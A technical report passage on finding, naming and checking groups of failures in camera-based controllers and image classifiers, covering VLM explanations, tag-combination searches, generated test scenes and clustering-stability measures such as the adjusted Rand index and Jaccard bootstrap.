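VisDiff returned "people interacting with objects" as one of its two best descriptions of the errors of two ImageNet classifiers. An object detector then separated the images with people from the rest. One classifier was right on 67% of the images with people and 70% of the others, and the second was right on 69% and 72%. The description reflects a real difference, but the gap is only three percentage points for each classifier, so it would be misleading to treat it as their main weakness.

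For a controller, the comparison set should contain successes from the same starting states and the same stage of the run. Suppose a group has 40 failures, and the tester has 400 such successes. A VLM suggests two names, "night" and "oncoming headlights", and a count gives these figures:

| Candidate name | Failures that fit | Successes that fit | Ratio of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 36 of 40 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 1.06 |
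| Oncoming headlights | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 15 |

"Night" fits nearly as large a share of the successes as of the failures. A captioner given only the failures would still output "night", because it fits more of them than "headlights" does. For "night", the ratio of the failure share to the success share has a 95% interval of about 0.95 to 1.18, which includes 1, or no difference. For "headlights", the interval is about 9 to 24.

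The ratio also makes it possible to estimate how dangerous each condition is. Assume that the 400 successes are a fair sample and that 2% of all scenes from these starting states end in this kind of failure. The failure rate among scenes with oncoming headlights is then

0.75 × 0.02 / (0.75 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 23%

while the same calculation for night gives 2.1%, practically the base rate. A team that believed the name "night" might collect thousands of dark, empty roads as training data and leave the weakness as it was.

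A high ratio is not enough on its own. If 2 of the 40 failures and none of the successes show a pink van, the ratio is infinite, but the van can explain at most two failures. The name "oncoming headlights" also leaves ten failures unexplained, and the tester should examine those separately before assuming they belong to the same mode.

The choice of successes to compare with the failures can also hide a cause. If the tester uses only successful night scenes, "night" cannot appear as a difference, even if the headlights cause failures only in the dark. Successes that match the failures in starting state but vary freely in appearance are safer for the first comparison. Closely matched pairs can then help narrow down the name.

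VLMs can miss small differences between similar images, though. *DiffSpot* (2026) tested 13 VLMs on pairs of web-page screenshots, some identical and the rest with one small change. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 47.2% of all cases correctly. It found 60.5% of the easy differences and 22.7% of the hard ones. These results may not apply to road scenes, and newer models may do better, but a tester can still include identical pairs as a check. A VLM that reports differences between identical images will also report false differences between failures and successes.

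### Names from the model's own concepts

Every method so far uses an outside model to infer from the images why the system under test failed. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, argue that such explanations are disconnected from the system's own reasoning and may carry over the biases of the model that generated them. They instead take the names from the system's own concepts. The system must therefore be a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts readable concepts, such as "blond hair" or "lake in the background", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

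Their method first looks for the concepts that drive the errors. It sets concept i to absent and then to present, and measures how far the classifier's answer moves:

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ with i absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ with i present ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ is the original distribution over answers, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The method keeps concepts with a high average T among the errors. A Gaussian mixture then groups the errors by how confidently the classifier predicted these concepts. To name a group, the method changes each concept again and selects those that most affect whether an image belongs to the group.

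A name of this kind contains more information than a caption because it also shows whether the classifier predicted each concept correctly. In one group, the classifier mistook land birds for waterbirds. A caption would probably mention the water behind them, but water alone did not cause the errors, since the classifier got about 80% of land birds on water right. The concepts suggest that size also contributed, because the classifier had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds. In other groups, every concept was correct but the answer was still wrong, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training.

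Konforti and colleagues also ran two captioning approaches on their groups. For one group of women whom a classifier had labelled as men, the keyword method produced "native" and Domino produced "man". Neither word explains the errors, and "man" repeats the classifier's wrong answer. The example supports their case, but they judged the names by eye on selected groups, so it does not show how often captions fail.

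Konforti and colleagues' numerical comparison covers the groups but not their names. On a dataset of celebrity faces with known weaknesses, 84% to 92% of the ten most typical members of each group belonged to the right known group with their method, compared with 63% to 64% for Domino. The test was made easier by concept lists that included the attributes behind the known weaknesses. For example, when they coloured some handwritten digits red to create a false cue, they added "red" to the list. They acknowledge that the method depends on complete and accurate concept labels.

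Few driving networks have such a bottleneck, but the taxiing controller of Katz and colleagues comes close, since it steers by its estimates of offset and heading. The method could report that a group of this controller's failures stems from a wrong offset estimate. That would accurately describe the controller's reasoning, but it would be a poor name for the group, because the painted strip and the invisible centreline can both cause this error. The tester would still need something that analyses the image to tell the two causes apart.

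### How often a VLM's description fits

The measurement closest to a camera-based controller comes from robotics. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 simulated runs of OpenVLA, a network that moves a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. About half of the runs failed. The researchers split the network's internal activity into 2,048 features and selected those whose strong activity was associated with failure or success. For each selected feature and task, they had a vision-language model describe the pattern from three clips in which the feature became active and one successful demonstration.

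A second VLM, given only the description, then scored clips that the first had not used. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a clip in which the feature was active scores higher than one in which it was not. The average over 12 descriptions was 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the second VLM received a description of a different feature, the average was still 0.58, so a good part of the apparent success came from descriptions that would fit many clips.

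The scores behind these averages vary widely. A description of a robot placing a book in a desk organiser scored 0.97, but a description borrowed from another feature scored 0.92 on the same clips, so the original was accurate but hardly specific to its feature. For one feature, 29 of the 30 runs in which it was most active failed. The VLM described it as an open gripper approaching a coffee pot, which is also what a successful run looks like. That description scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while a borrowed one scored 0.95.

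With about 24 clips per description, each score is uncertain by roughly ±0.2, and Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses. Even a perfect score would show only that the description matches the feature. The VLM itself classed two of the six descriptions for failure-related features as early signs of failure, three as ordinary progress on the task and one as unclear.

VLMs do better on narrow questions, as they did when Detect had them judge whether glasses had appeared in a portrait, so it makes sense to let a VLM propose names freely and then test each one with many yes-or-no questions. The proposed names may also vary between runs, which would affect the taxonomy's stability.

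### Checking a name on fresh scenes

*GH-ESD* (2025) applies this principle to object detection and segmentation. A language model and visual evidence supply hypotheses about when errors occur, a VLM finds the objects that match each hypothesis, and a statistical test checks whether errors are associated with those matches. The test has to use new data. If 30 candidate names each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, one or two worthless names will pass on average, and a name will look more accurate on the images it was based on.

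A tester can start by mixing unseen scenes from the group with unseen scenes from elsewhere. A second judge, either a person or a different VLM, gets only these scenes and the group's name, and sorts the scenes by whether the name fits. As in the robot study, the tester should repeat the sorting with other groups' names. If the judge sorts the scenes equally well with one of those names, the original is too vague.

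This only establishes that the name describes the group. The tester can check whether it also describes a way of failing by generating new scenes that fit the name, running the controller on them, and measuring the failure rate. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, did this for an image classifier. They generated pictures of flies from a plain prompt, captioned the ones the classifier got wrong, and used the captions as prompts for new pictures. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. They tested each sentence of the caption separately, then dropped adjectives until "it is on a flower" remained. The classifier failed on 0.48% of ordinary generated flies and on 4.11% of flies on flowers.

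This kind of pruning works for long names in general. If a VLM returns the name "wet road at night with oncoming headlights", the tester can generate scenes for each part separately and keep only the parts that raise the failure rate, alone or in combination.

To check whether the generator caused the errors, Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with other image sources. On 30 DALL·E 2 pictures per prompt, the classifier mistook no ordinary flies for bees but nine of the flies on flowers. Among 30 real photographs from a web search, the number also rose, from zero to two, though two photographs are weak evidence. The classifier failed on 8% of flies in real test photographs but on only 0.48% of generated ones, probably because the generator draws unusually typical flies. Error rates on generated images can be used to rank names, but they do not predict how often a controller will fail on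 the road.

The tester can judge a name by comparing the failure rate of scenes generated from it with the group's own failure rate. Suppose the controller fails on 72 of 100 fresh codes from a group, 34 of 100 scenes generated from the group's name, and 3 of 100 ordinary scenes from the same starting states. The name describes something relevant to the failures, since 34% is far above 3%. It also leaves something out, because the interval for 34 of 100 runs from about 26% to 44%, well below 72%. Perhaps the headlights matter only on a bend. The tester can compare the 34 failures with the 66 successes to look for a more exact name.

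If the generator does not accept text, the tester can render random codes and keep those the judge classifies as fitting the name, but the judge must be very accurate. Suppose the condition is present in 5% of scenes, and the judge accepts 90% of the scenes that fit and 5% of those that do not. It then accepts 45 fitting scenes and about 48 others out of every 1,000. A condition that causes failure 60% of the time would appear to cause it about 30% of the time.

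### When the generator cannot draw the name

With a video world model, a tester can also steer the noise towards a description, as *StressDream* (Seo et al.) does with "a collision occurs". To check a group's name, the tester should steer towards the condition it names, such as "an approaching car with bright headlights", and leave the outcome unspecified. If the description includes a collision, a high failure rate is not evidence that the headlights cause failures. The VLM that guides the steering should not also judge the result, because its score can rise without any meaningful change in the video.

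Steering can only bring out events that the world model has learned to produce. Seo and colleagues tried to steer two versions of the driving model Vista towards collisions. Only the version with additional training on collision videos produced them. The original version's steered videos matched the description less well than random samples from the other version. In the robot experiments, coffee beans spilled from an open bag but not from a closed one, which is the desired behaviour. A tester who sees no collision may not know whether a collision was implausible in that scene or missing from the training videos.

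Image generators fail to follow a name in less obvious ways. Wiles and colleagues prompted one for a salt shaker with a lemon slice on its side and got a lemon without a visible shaker. Of 100 generated crayfish, nine were blue, while an estimated one in 10,000 real crayfish is. Sometimes the caption is at fault. The classifier labelled one crayfish a chain-link fence for reasons a person could see at once, but the caption listed the animal's colour and antennae without enough detail to recreate the picture.

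The tester therefore needs to look at the fresh scenes before counting failures. If most of them do not show the named condition, a low failure rate is no evidence against the name. Another generator, a conventional simulator or a few staged recordings may show the condition. Until one of them does, the taxonomy should list the name as untested.

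## Describing each failure first and grouping the descriptions

Even a good name does not fix a group whose members failed for different reasons. To avoid such groups, a tester can first describe every failure in words and then group the descriptions. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) call this order "tag-then-slice", where a slice is a subset of the data on which a model does badly. They call the opposite order, grouping the failures and then naming the groups, "slice-then-tag".

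The reason to describe failures before grouping them is that two images can be close in an embedding even when their failures have different causes. Alblas and colleagues corrupted dog pictures in five ways, but the pictures formed only three groups. Snow was grouped with rain, and motion blur was grouped with blacking out part of the picture. Blur and a blocked lens need different remedies, but the silhouette score of 0.87 indicated well-separated groups and didn't reveal that the two had been merged. In a set of 2,197 images of military vehicles from three collections, most of the 22 groups held images from a single collection, so the embedding had largely sorted the images by origin.

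### Searching for combinations of tags

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) measured how well closeness in CLIP's embedding matches what people can describe, using celebrity faces with 40 possible tags and birds with 312. Two faces with at least five tags in common were further apart than two random faces 34% of the time. The figure would be 50% if tags had no bearing on distance, so the embedding reflects them loosely.

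Near neighbours had little in common. On average, only 2.9 tags applied to at least 80% of the 50 faces closest to a random face. Yet the same face typically shared a set of 7.6 tags with at least 50 other faces across the dataset. For birds, the figures were 1.5 and 12.3. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the larger figures come from picking the best set of tags for each image. Even so, clustering by these distances will miss many groups that a person could easily describe.

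Rezaei and colleagues therefore start with the tags. A pretrained tagging model lists what it recognises in every image, whether or not the classifier got that image right. The method then tries all combinations of up to four tags within each class. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on the class and A(S) its accuracy on the images that have every tag in the set S. The set counts as a failure mode if it covers enough images and

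A(S) ≤ A − a, and A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + b for every tag t in S

The first condition requires a large drop in accuracy, usually a = 30 percentage points. The second rules out unnecessary tags by requiring that dropping any one tag leave an easier set of images. The margin b is 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

On a dataset of 17 animal classes, the search took less than five minutes and returned 132 failure modes. One was a black ape hanging from a branch. On unseen images, the classifier recognised 41% of the apes with all three tags, 55% to 56% with any two, and 69% to 73% with any one. A method that tests one keyword at a time would have underestimated this weakness.

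About 100 tags per class give some 4.1 million combinations of up to four tags, so a few could qualify as failure modes by chance, even though the method ignores sets of fewer than 30 images. Checking the modes on unseen images is therefore essential. In that check, about 86% of the 132 modes still showed a drop of at least 25 points.

Some of the tags are wrong. On 100 butterfly pictures, about 87% of the tagging model's answers were correct, and it found 82% of the tags that applied. A tag may also refer to the wrong thing, as when "white" describes the background and not the fox. The overlap between modes is a bigger problem for a taxonomy. The list for wolves includes "den", "den + hide" and "hide + lay", so one picture can count towards several modes and the frequencies need not add up to 100%.

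The lists can also become very long. Chen and colleagues had GPT propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, then searched combinations of three. They found 1,086 failing combinations for a classifier of five kinds of bear and 4,808 for a detector of cars and pedestrians. The search is fast because adding a tag never increases the number of matching images, so when a combination matches too few images, the search can skip every larger combination that contains it. Somebody would still have to merge thousands of combinations into a few modes.

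### Explaining whole failures

Tags describe single pictures better than events. "Van" and "lane line" may both apply to a frame, but they don't record that the van hid the line just before the car drifted. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data*, instead have a VLM explain each failure in sentences. This is the first version, posted in June 2025, of the paper that formally states the taxonomy task. They have since revised the paper and added experiments.

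The method first selects frames from the end of the recording, up to and including the failure, at a reduced frame rate so that they fit the VLM's limited input and still show the sequence of events. The VLM is then prompted to describe the scene and the robot's behaviour before inferring a plausible cause.

A language model then sorts all the explanations together into named failure modes and estimates how frequent each mode is. Because the result depends on the wording of the prompt, another model writes three alternative prompts, and the grouping runs again with each. A further model merges overlapping modes across the lists and makes their names consistent. Finally, a language model assigns each explanation to one of the resulting modes or flags it as an outlier if it fits none. If the model uses this flag, it keeps rare failures from disappearing into a large group.

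When several things go wrong in a run, people need a rule for choosing the cause. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a taxonomy of robot failures in which people classified each run by the earliest error that led to the failure. *Failing Forward* (2026) also takes the earliest meaningful failure as the root cause. A VLM wrote the first labels for that paper, and people reviewed and corrected them. The rule suits a closed loop, where one early misreading can produce a series of later errors.

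### How well the explanations and categories match experts'

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on RoboFail, a small dataset of robot failures in household tasks, for which experts had defined eight failure modes. The VLM's explanation matched the experts' in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of the real ones. Its explanations of real failures were wrong too often for anyone to accept one without checking it.

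In *Guardian* (2025), a VLM trained to detect robot failures recognised 91% of successful actions but only 76% of failed ones. In many of the failures it missed, the correct object ended up in the wrong position. VLMs may also overlook misjudged lane offsets, since these are errors of position too.

To compare the whole taxonomy with the experts', Gupta and colleagues had a language model score the similarity Sᵢⱼ, from 0 to 1, between each discovered mode i and each expert mode j. With L discovered modes and N expert modes, they computed

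precision = (1/L) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ, coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ

and combined the two in a harmonic mean, the alignment score. For comparison they used BERTopic, which clusters text embeddings and describes each cluster by its typical words. In a stronger version, a language model summarises each cluster.

| Way of grouping the explanations | Precision | Coverage | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
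| BERTopic with summaries by a language model | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| One grouping by a language model, average of four runs | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Reconciled groupings | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

A single grouping scored slightly worse than the stronger version of BERTopic, so the method's lead depends on the reconciliation. The lead is also less impressive than it looks, because with only eight expert modes, the rise in coverage from 0.900 to 1.000 amounts to less than one additional mode. The alignment score also doesn't penalise splitting an expert mode into several. If five discovered modes all matched the same expert mode perfectly, precision would still be perfect.

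The score also compares only the lists of categories, not which failures belong to them. If a wrong explanation ends up in a correctly named mode, the list stays the same but the frequencies are distorted. Gupta and colleagues tested the assignment step separately and found a weighted F1 score of 85.5%. This measure combines precision and recall for each mode and gives larger modes more weight. Assigning each explanation to the mode with the most similar text embedding scored only 32.4%. Distances can therefore still be misleading after failures are turned into text, and much of the improvement seems to come from having a language model read the explanations.

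### Car crashes and office corridors

The dashcam experiment used 1,500 videos, each about 40 seconds long, of crashes and near misses involving human drivers. The largest failure modes were rear-end collisions caused by following too closely (35%), right-of-way violations at junctions (25%) and unsafe cut-ins or lane changes (18%). Impaired visibility, such as glare, accounted for 7%. These percentages are the language model's estimates, so a tester should replace them with counts after the assignment step.

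BERTopic produced much less useful groups from the same explanations. One group's typical words were "silver, the, lane, ego", and another's included "white" and "sedan", so BERTopic had apparently separated some accidents by car colour.

Gupta and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the Volpe Center's typology of pre-crash situations, which the US Department of Transportation uses, and found that theirs covers most of its major types, but they did not measure the agreement. The standard categories of road accidents probably also appear in the internet text used to train a language model, so the model might have produced a similar list from very few of the explanations. The categories also mostly describe what happened on the road. "Rear-end collision" would be a poor category for a camera-based controller's failures if glare caused some of the collisions and a missed brake light caused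 others.

The indoor experiment is closer to this report's subject. A wheeled robot drove through a simulated office using camera images, its own speed and a goal position, and its collisions formed the dataset. The failure modes included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps. Several, such as protruding corners, glass doors and blank walls, matched causes that Chakraborty and Bansal had earlier found by hand. Bansal is an author of both papers, and the comparison again has no numerical score, but it shows that the method can recover visual causes from a closed-loop controller without labels. Gupta and colleagues did not change the walls or doors to see whether the robot would then succeed. They acknowledge that a VLM's explanation can be plausible but wrong, and suggest checking causes in simulation.

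### Proposing causes and testing them

A tester can also begin with a list of suspected causes and see which ones the failures support. *GH-ESD*, a method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, does this for object detectors. A language model lists general difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", and a second set of hypotheses comes from captions of the images. For each hypothesis h and image region u, a VLM answers whether h is true of u. Its raw scores for the two possible answers give

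c = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

which is near 1 when the VLM strongly favours "yes". Regions with c below 0.5 drop out. The method sorts the rest by c, fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. If "bicycle partly hidden by a person" names a real weakness, the detector should err more often as c rises. The hypothesis "very distant cars" failed this test because the errors followed no consistent trend.

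Picking the steepest of many windows makes chance results more likely, especially since a window may hold only five regions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a rank correlation with a significance test. Its F1 score was nearly the same (0.78 compared with 0.77), and it remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses. On average, the trend test's F1 score was only 3.7% higher than that of a simple threshold on the error rate, so most of the method's advantage probably comes from the hypotheses.

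Whole phrases did better than combinations of tags on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, for which experts had defined 21 failure patterns in object detection. The phrase-based method kept 102 hypotheses. A language model judged 74% of them relevant to a known pattern, and together they covered 90% of the patterns. HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% were relevant, and covered 71% of the patterns. Tags cannot easily express "a dumpster that looks like a truck". However, the benchmark is tidier than a real failure log because Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the defined patterns with the correct answer.

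For a controller, the tester would score the frames of each run instead of image regions, then check whether higher-scoring runs fail more often than lower-scoring runs from the same starting states.

### Describing failures from a generator

A latent search stores each failure as numbers, so the tester first has to turn it back into images by replaying the run from its starting state with the original codes, random seed and commands, and saving the decoded frames. The tester should then give the VLM the window of frames stored with each failure, along with the controller's commands and those of a reference controller that has access to the true state. Without these commands, the VLM may explain a correct turn as if it were an error.

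The images must also contain enough detail for a VLM to describe. The taxiing generator's 8-by-16-pixel images contain very little, but the video world models of 2026 produce ordinary-looking camera footage.

Someone who knows that a run failed can usually find a reason for it in the image, and a VLM may do the same. The tester can check this by including some successful runs labelled as failures. If the VLM explains these as confidently as the real failures, its explanations are not worth grouping. The tester should also have the VLM describe successful runs without telling it the outcome. PRIME and *GH-ESD* use both correct and wrong answers, so they can measure whether a condition raises the error rate. The taxonomy of Gupta and colleagues cannot show this because it uses only failures.

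A VLM is not always necessary. Humeniuk and colleagues used fixed rules to produce their event sequences. Such rules need little computation and give repeatable results, but they can detect only predefined events.

### Losing the link to latent space

Failures with similar descriptions may be scattered across latent space. Scenes described as "dazzled by oncoming headlights" may come from codes that are far apart, and a code halfway between two of them may produce an empty road at noon. The tester therefore cannot sample new failures directly from the group, as one can from a Gaussian mixture.

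In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) show how useful it can be to convert a group of failures back into an input that reproduces them. They tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation by adding errors to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, but a trained search caused one in about 95% of 300 runs. They compressed 300 failing error sequences with principal component analysis, grouped them with k-means, and converted the three group centres back into error sequences. These sequences caused collisions again in every scenario tested. A written description of a group does not provide such an input. However, these failures were unusually easy to average, because the planner received positions instead of images and the search tended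 to repeat one pattern.

The tester can still filter random scenes by the description, as when checking a name, but if the description fits 2% of scenes, finding 100 new examples means decoding and judging about 5,000. A generator that accepts text greatly reduces this work. Chen and colleagues extended groups through words in another way, by replacing one tag in a failing combination with the most similar tag for the same attribute. Performance on the new combinations fell by 7.6% in image classification and 64.6% in object detection.

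The tester can also cluster the latent codes within each text group. If 300 "headlight" failures fall into four compact regions, the tester can sample new codes from each region to check whether the controller fails throughout it. The four regions remain one entry in the taxonomy unless further tests reveal different causes.

### When to describe first

In published comparisons, whether it works better to describe or group failures first varies by problem. The table shows results from *GH-ESD* alongside FACTS, which clusters CLIP embeddings. The measure is the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belong to the known failure pattern.

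| Dataset | FACTS, groups first | *GH-ESD*, hypotheses first |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hair colour in celebrity faces | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Objects in strongly misleading contexts | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Object-detection failures defined by experts | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Describing failures before grouping them works as well as grouping them first when the cause is a plain background. Describing first works better when the cause is a relation between objects, although FACTS was at a disadvantage in the last row because it treated a whole image as wrong if any object in it was wrong.

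Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, compared images and text more directly. They planted three kinds of fault in chest X-ray classifiers, then used the same method to cluster embeddings of either the images or the written medical reports. By the same measure, the reports scored 0.74 and the images 0.62 when the fault concerned a rarely seen side view. The two scores were within about 0.02 of each other on the other two faults. Short texts made from the scans' technical records did best on the side views, at 0.91, because the records list the angle. These texts scored only 0.36 on mislabelled frontal views, and more than half of the runs produced no valid group.

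Describing failures first is better when the cause involves a relation or a sequence of events, when the frames are clear enough for a VLM, and when latent distances mean little, as with the million noise values of a video world model. Grouping codes or image features first is better when the latent code is short, when the images are too crude to describe, or when the tester needs new failures for further tests. It can also find a visual pattern that nobody has a word for or that a VLM overlooks.

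With a few hundred failures, a tester can group them both by text description and by features, then compare the groups. A text group that spans several feature groups may be one failure mode that the feature clustering split, as in the tests of Attaoui and colleagues. If one feature group contains several descriptions, either the VLM has worded the same cause differently or the embedding has merged different causes. The tester can find out which by editing the suspected cause in a few of those scenes and rerunning the controller.

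## Testing whether a failure taxonomy is stable

A tester who repeats the procedure on the same controller will rarely get the same list of failure modes. The second search may find other failures, and a newer VLM may describe the original ones differently. The tester needs to know how large these differences are before treating a change in the list as a change in the controller.

### What can change the list

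The search's results depend on its random seed and the number of runs. Given the 37% chance of detecting a 2% mode among 200 failures, if two such searches differ only in their seed, there is a 47% chance (2 × 0.37 × 0.63) that one detects the mode and the other misses it. More runs help, unless the search concentrates them around failures it has already found.

Retraining the generator changes which scenes it can draw and where they lie in latent space. A different embedding changes which failures are close together. Clustering settings can matter just as much. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted known weaknesses in classifiers and found that a method called Spotlight detected 88% of them when its main setting was 0.01 or 0.02, but only about half at 0.005 or 0.04.

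The VLM's version and prompt also affect the result, so the tester should record the version and the exact prompt with every description. If the VLM runs on a company's servers, its version may change between tests.

### Measuring agreement between two groupings

The group numbers in each run are arbitrary, so the simplest measure pairs up the groups in the way that lets the most failures keep their group. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, gives the share that still changes group as the minimal matching distance:

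d(C, C′) = min over π of (1/n) Σ 1[C(xᵢ) ≠ π(C′(xᵢ))]

Here C and C′ are two groupings of the same n failures, and π is a renumbering of the groups. Suppose two runs each split 100 failures into groups of 50:

| | Run 2, group A | Run 2, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, group A | 40 | 10 |
| Run 1, group B | 10 | 40 |

The runs agree on 80 failures, so the distance is 0.2. That sounds good, but two unrelated splits of this kind would agree on about half the failures anyway. The adjusted Rand index, which Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, introduced, corrects for chance. It counts pairs of failures that a run puts in the same group. A group of m failures contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the index is

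ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), with E = P₁P₂/P and M = (P₁ + P₂)/2

where S is the number of pairs that both runs put together, P₁ and P₂ are the numbers that each run puts together, and P is the number of all pairs. In the example, the four cells give S = 780 + 45 + 45 + 780 = 1,650. Each run puts 2 × 1,225 = 2,450 pairs together, out of 4,950. Chance would give E = 2,450²/4,950 ≈ 1,213, so the index is (1,650 − 1,213)/(2,450 − 1,213) ≈ 0.35. Identical groupings score 1, and random groupings of the same sizes score about 0. Since "80% agreement" and "an index of 0.35" describe the same result, the tester should publish the cross-table too.

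*Understanding partition comparison indices* (2019) shows that the adjusted Rand index mainly reflects agreement on the large groups. Suppose run 1 divides 500 failures into groups of 240, 240 and 20, and run 2 splits the 20 evenly between the other two groups. The index is still 0.92, although one of the three failure modes has disappeared.

The Jaccard similarity gives every group its own score. For two sets A and B, it is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the share of their combined members that belong to both. The two large groups score 240/250, or 0.96, while the best match for the lost mode scores 10/260, or 0.04.

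To test stability, the tester draws a bootstrap sample (a random sample of the failures with replacement) and clusters it. For each original group, the tester finds the best match among the new groups and records the Jaccard similarity between the two, counting only failures in the sample. The tester repeats this about 100 times, and the average similarity is the group's stability. R Documentation's *clusterboot* page, by Christian Hennig, suggests that a stable group should score at least 0.75 and a highly stable one at least 0.85. A group between 0.6 and 0.75 may reflect a pattern, but its exact members are doubtful, and a group below 0.6 should not be trusted.

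The standard bootstrap can be misleading when the failures come from a latent search. It samples some failures more than once, and a density-based program such as HDBSCAN may group the copies as a dense cluster, so random subsets without repeats are safer. Failures from one local search are also near-copies of each other, and almost every sample will include some of them, so their group looks stable even if it is unrepresentative. Resampling whole searches instead of single failures avoids this.

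### Changing one thing at a time

The tester starts with a reference run and repeats it with identical settings, because a VLM can give different answers to the same prompt. The differences between these repeats are the background against which to judge everything else. Each further run changes one item:

| What changes | What stays fixed | How to compare membership |
|---|---|---|
| Search seed or budget | Generator, embedding, clustering, VLM | Sort each run's failures into the other run's groups |
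| Generator | Controller, search method, budget, embedding, clustering, VLM | The same, using the decoded images |
| Embedding or clustering settings | The stored failures | Adjusted Rand index, and Jaccard similarity per group |
| VLM version or prompt | The stored failures | The same if the descriptions determine the groups; otherwise only the names can change |

A last run should change everything together, since two harmless changes may have a large effect in combination.

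Names need their own comparison. "Night glare" and "dazzled by oncoming headlights" share no words but may pick out the same scenes. One judge, a person or a VLM, can sort the same fresh scenes twice, once with each run's names. Cohen's kappa then measures the agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For the cross-table above, κ would be (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

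The tester also measures each group's failure rate in both runs with fresh codes. If 72 of 100 codes fail in one run and 64 of 100 in the other, the difference of 8 percentage points has a 95% interval of about ±13 points, so it may be chance. A group's members, name and failure rate don't always change together. A third of the members may change between runs while the name and failure rate stay the same, which would matter little to an engineer. If the members and name stay the same but the failure rate falls from 70% to 20%, the mode is much less dangerous than the first run suggested.

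### Matching groups from two generators

Latent numbers have different meanings in different generators, even if the generators have the same design and training images. For example, the third number may control brightness in one and the position of a parked car in another. The distance between a code from one generator and a code from another is therefore meaningless.

The images can still be compared, though. The tester decodes the failures from both generators and embeds the images in a space independent of both, such as an early layer of the controller. A classifier trained on the first generator's groups then sorts the second generator's failures, and another does the reverse. Von Luxburg calls such a step an extension operator and warns that its bias is not obvious. Every failure is now assigned to a group in both groupings, so the tester can fill in a cross-table as before.

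The classifier needs a "none of these" option, or it will force new failure modes into old groups. But if the two generators produce images in different styles, the classifier may label nearly every new failure "none of these". To catch that problem beforehand, the tester can check whether scenes of the same state and condition from both generators lie close together in the embedding.

Old and new groups may not correspond one to one. *GH-ESD* notes that discovered and true groups can split or merge because people can describe errors at different levels of detail. If 55% of an old "glare" group falls into one new group and 40% into another, the old group has probably split, but strict one-to-one matching would count the 40% as lost.

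When an old group has no counterpart in the new taxonomy, the tester can use the new generator to draw scenes that fit the group's name. If the scenes show the named condition and the controller fails on them, the new search missed that failure mode. If the controller passes, the way the old generator drew the condition may have caused the original failures.

### Stable groups can still be wrong

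A clustering program that puts every failure into one group is perfectly stable but useless. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) uses this case to introduce a more general problem. It calls a method stable if the expected distance between its groupings of two independent samples shrinks to zero as the samples grow. It proves that a method that minimises an objective function, as ideal k-means does, is stable whenever a single grouping minimises that function, even if that grouping has the wrong number of groups.

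Their simplest example is a set of points spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any k, cutting the interval into k equal pieces minimizes the k-means objective, so k-means is stable for every k even though the points form no groups. If a controller's failures were spread evenly from dusk to full darkness, k-means with k = 3 would return the same three "modes" each time. SpRAy's nine suggested groups in a mostly continuous cloud of heatmaps could pass a stability test for the same reason.

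In another example, the points fill two equal intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and k is 3. Splitting either interval gives the same k-means error, so the interval k-means splits varies from sample to sample. But if the right interval holds slightly more points, k-means always splits that one, so the result is stable even though three clusters is the wrong answer.

Von Luxburg is more optimistic in a later review because k-means in practice starts from random centres and may stop before it reaches the best solution. For two well-separated clouds of points on a line and a suitable choice of starting centres, it reliably finds both when k = 2. When k = 3, it splits one cloud in about half the runs and the other in the rest. Instability is therefore a useful sign of too many groups. With too few groups, the result may be stable or unstable depending on small details of the data. Von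 Luxburg expects these results to be useful for around ten compact groups, but not for a hundred groups or for long, curved ones.

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) relate the stability of a grouping to where the boundaries between its groups lie. A grouping is stable if few points lie near these boundaries, but a stable grouping can also have a boundary that cuts through a dense region of points. They also show that no finite sample can guarantee the true stability without strong assumptions about the data.

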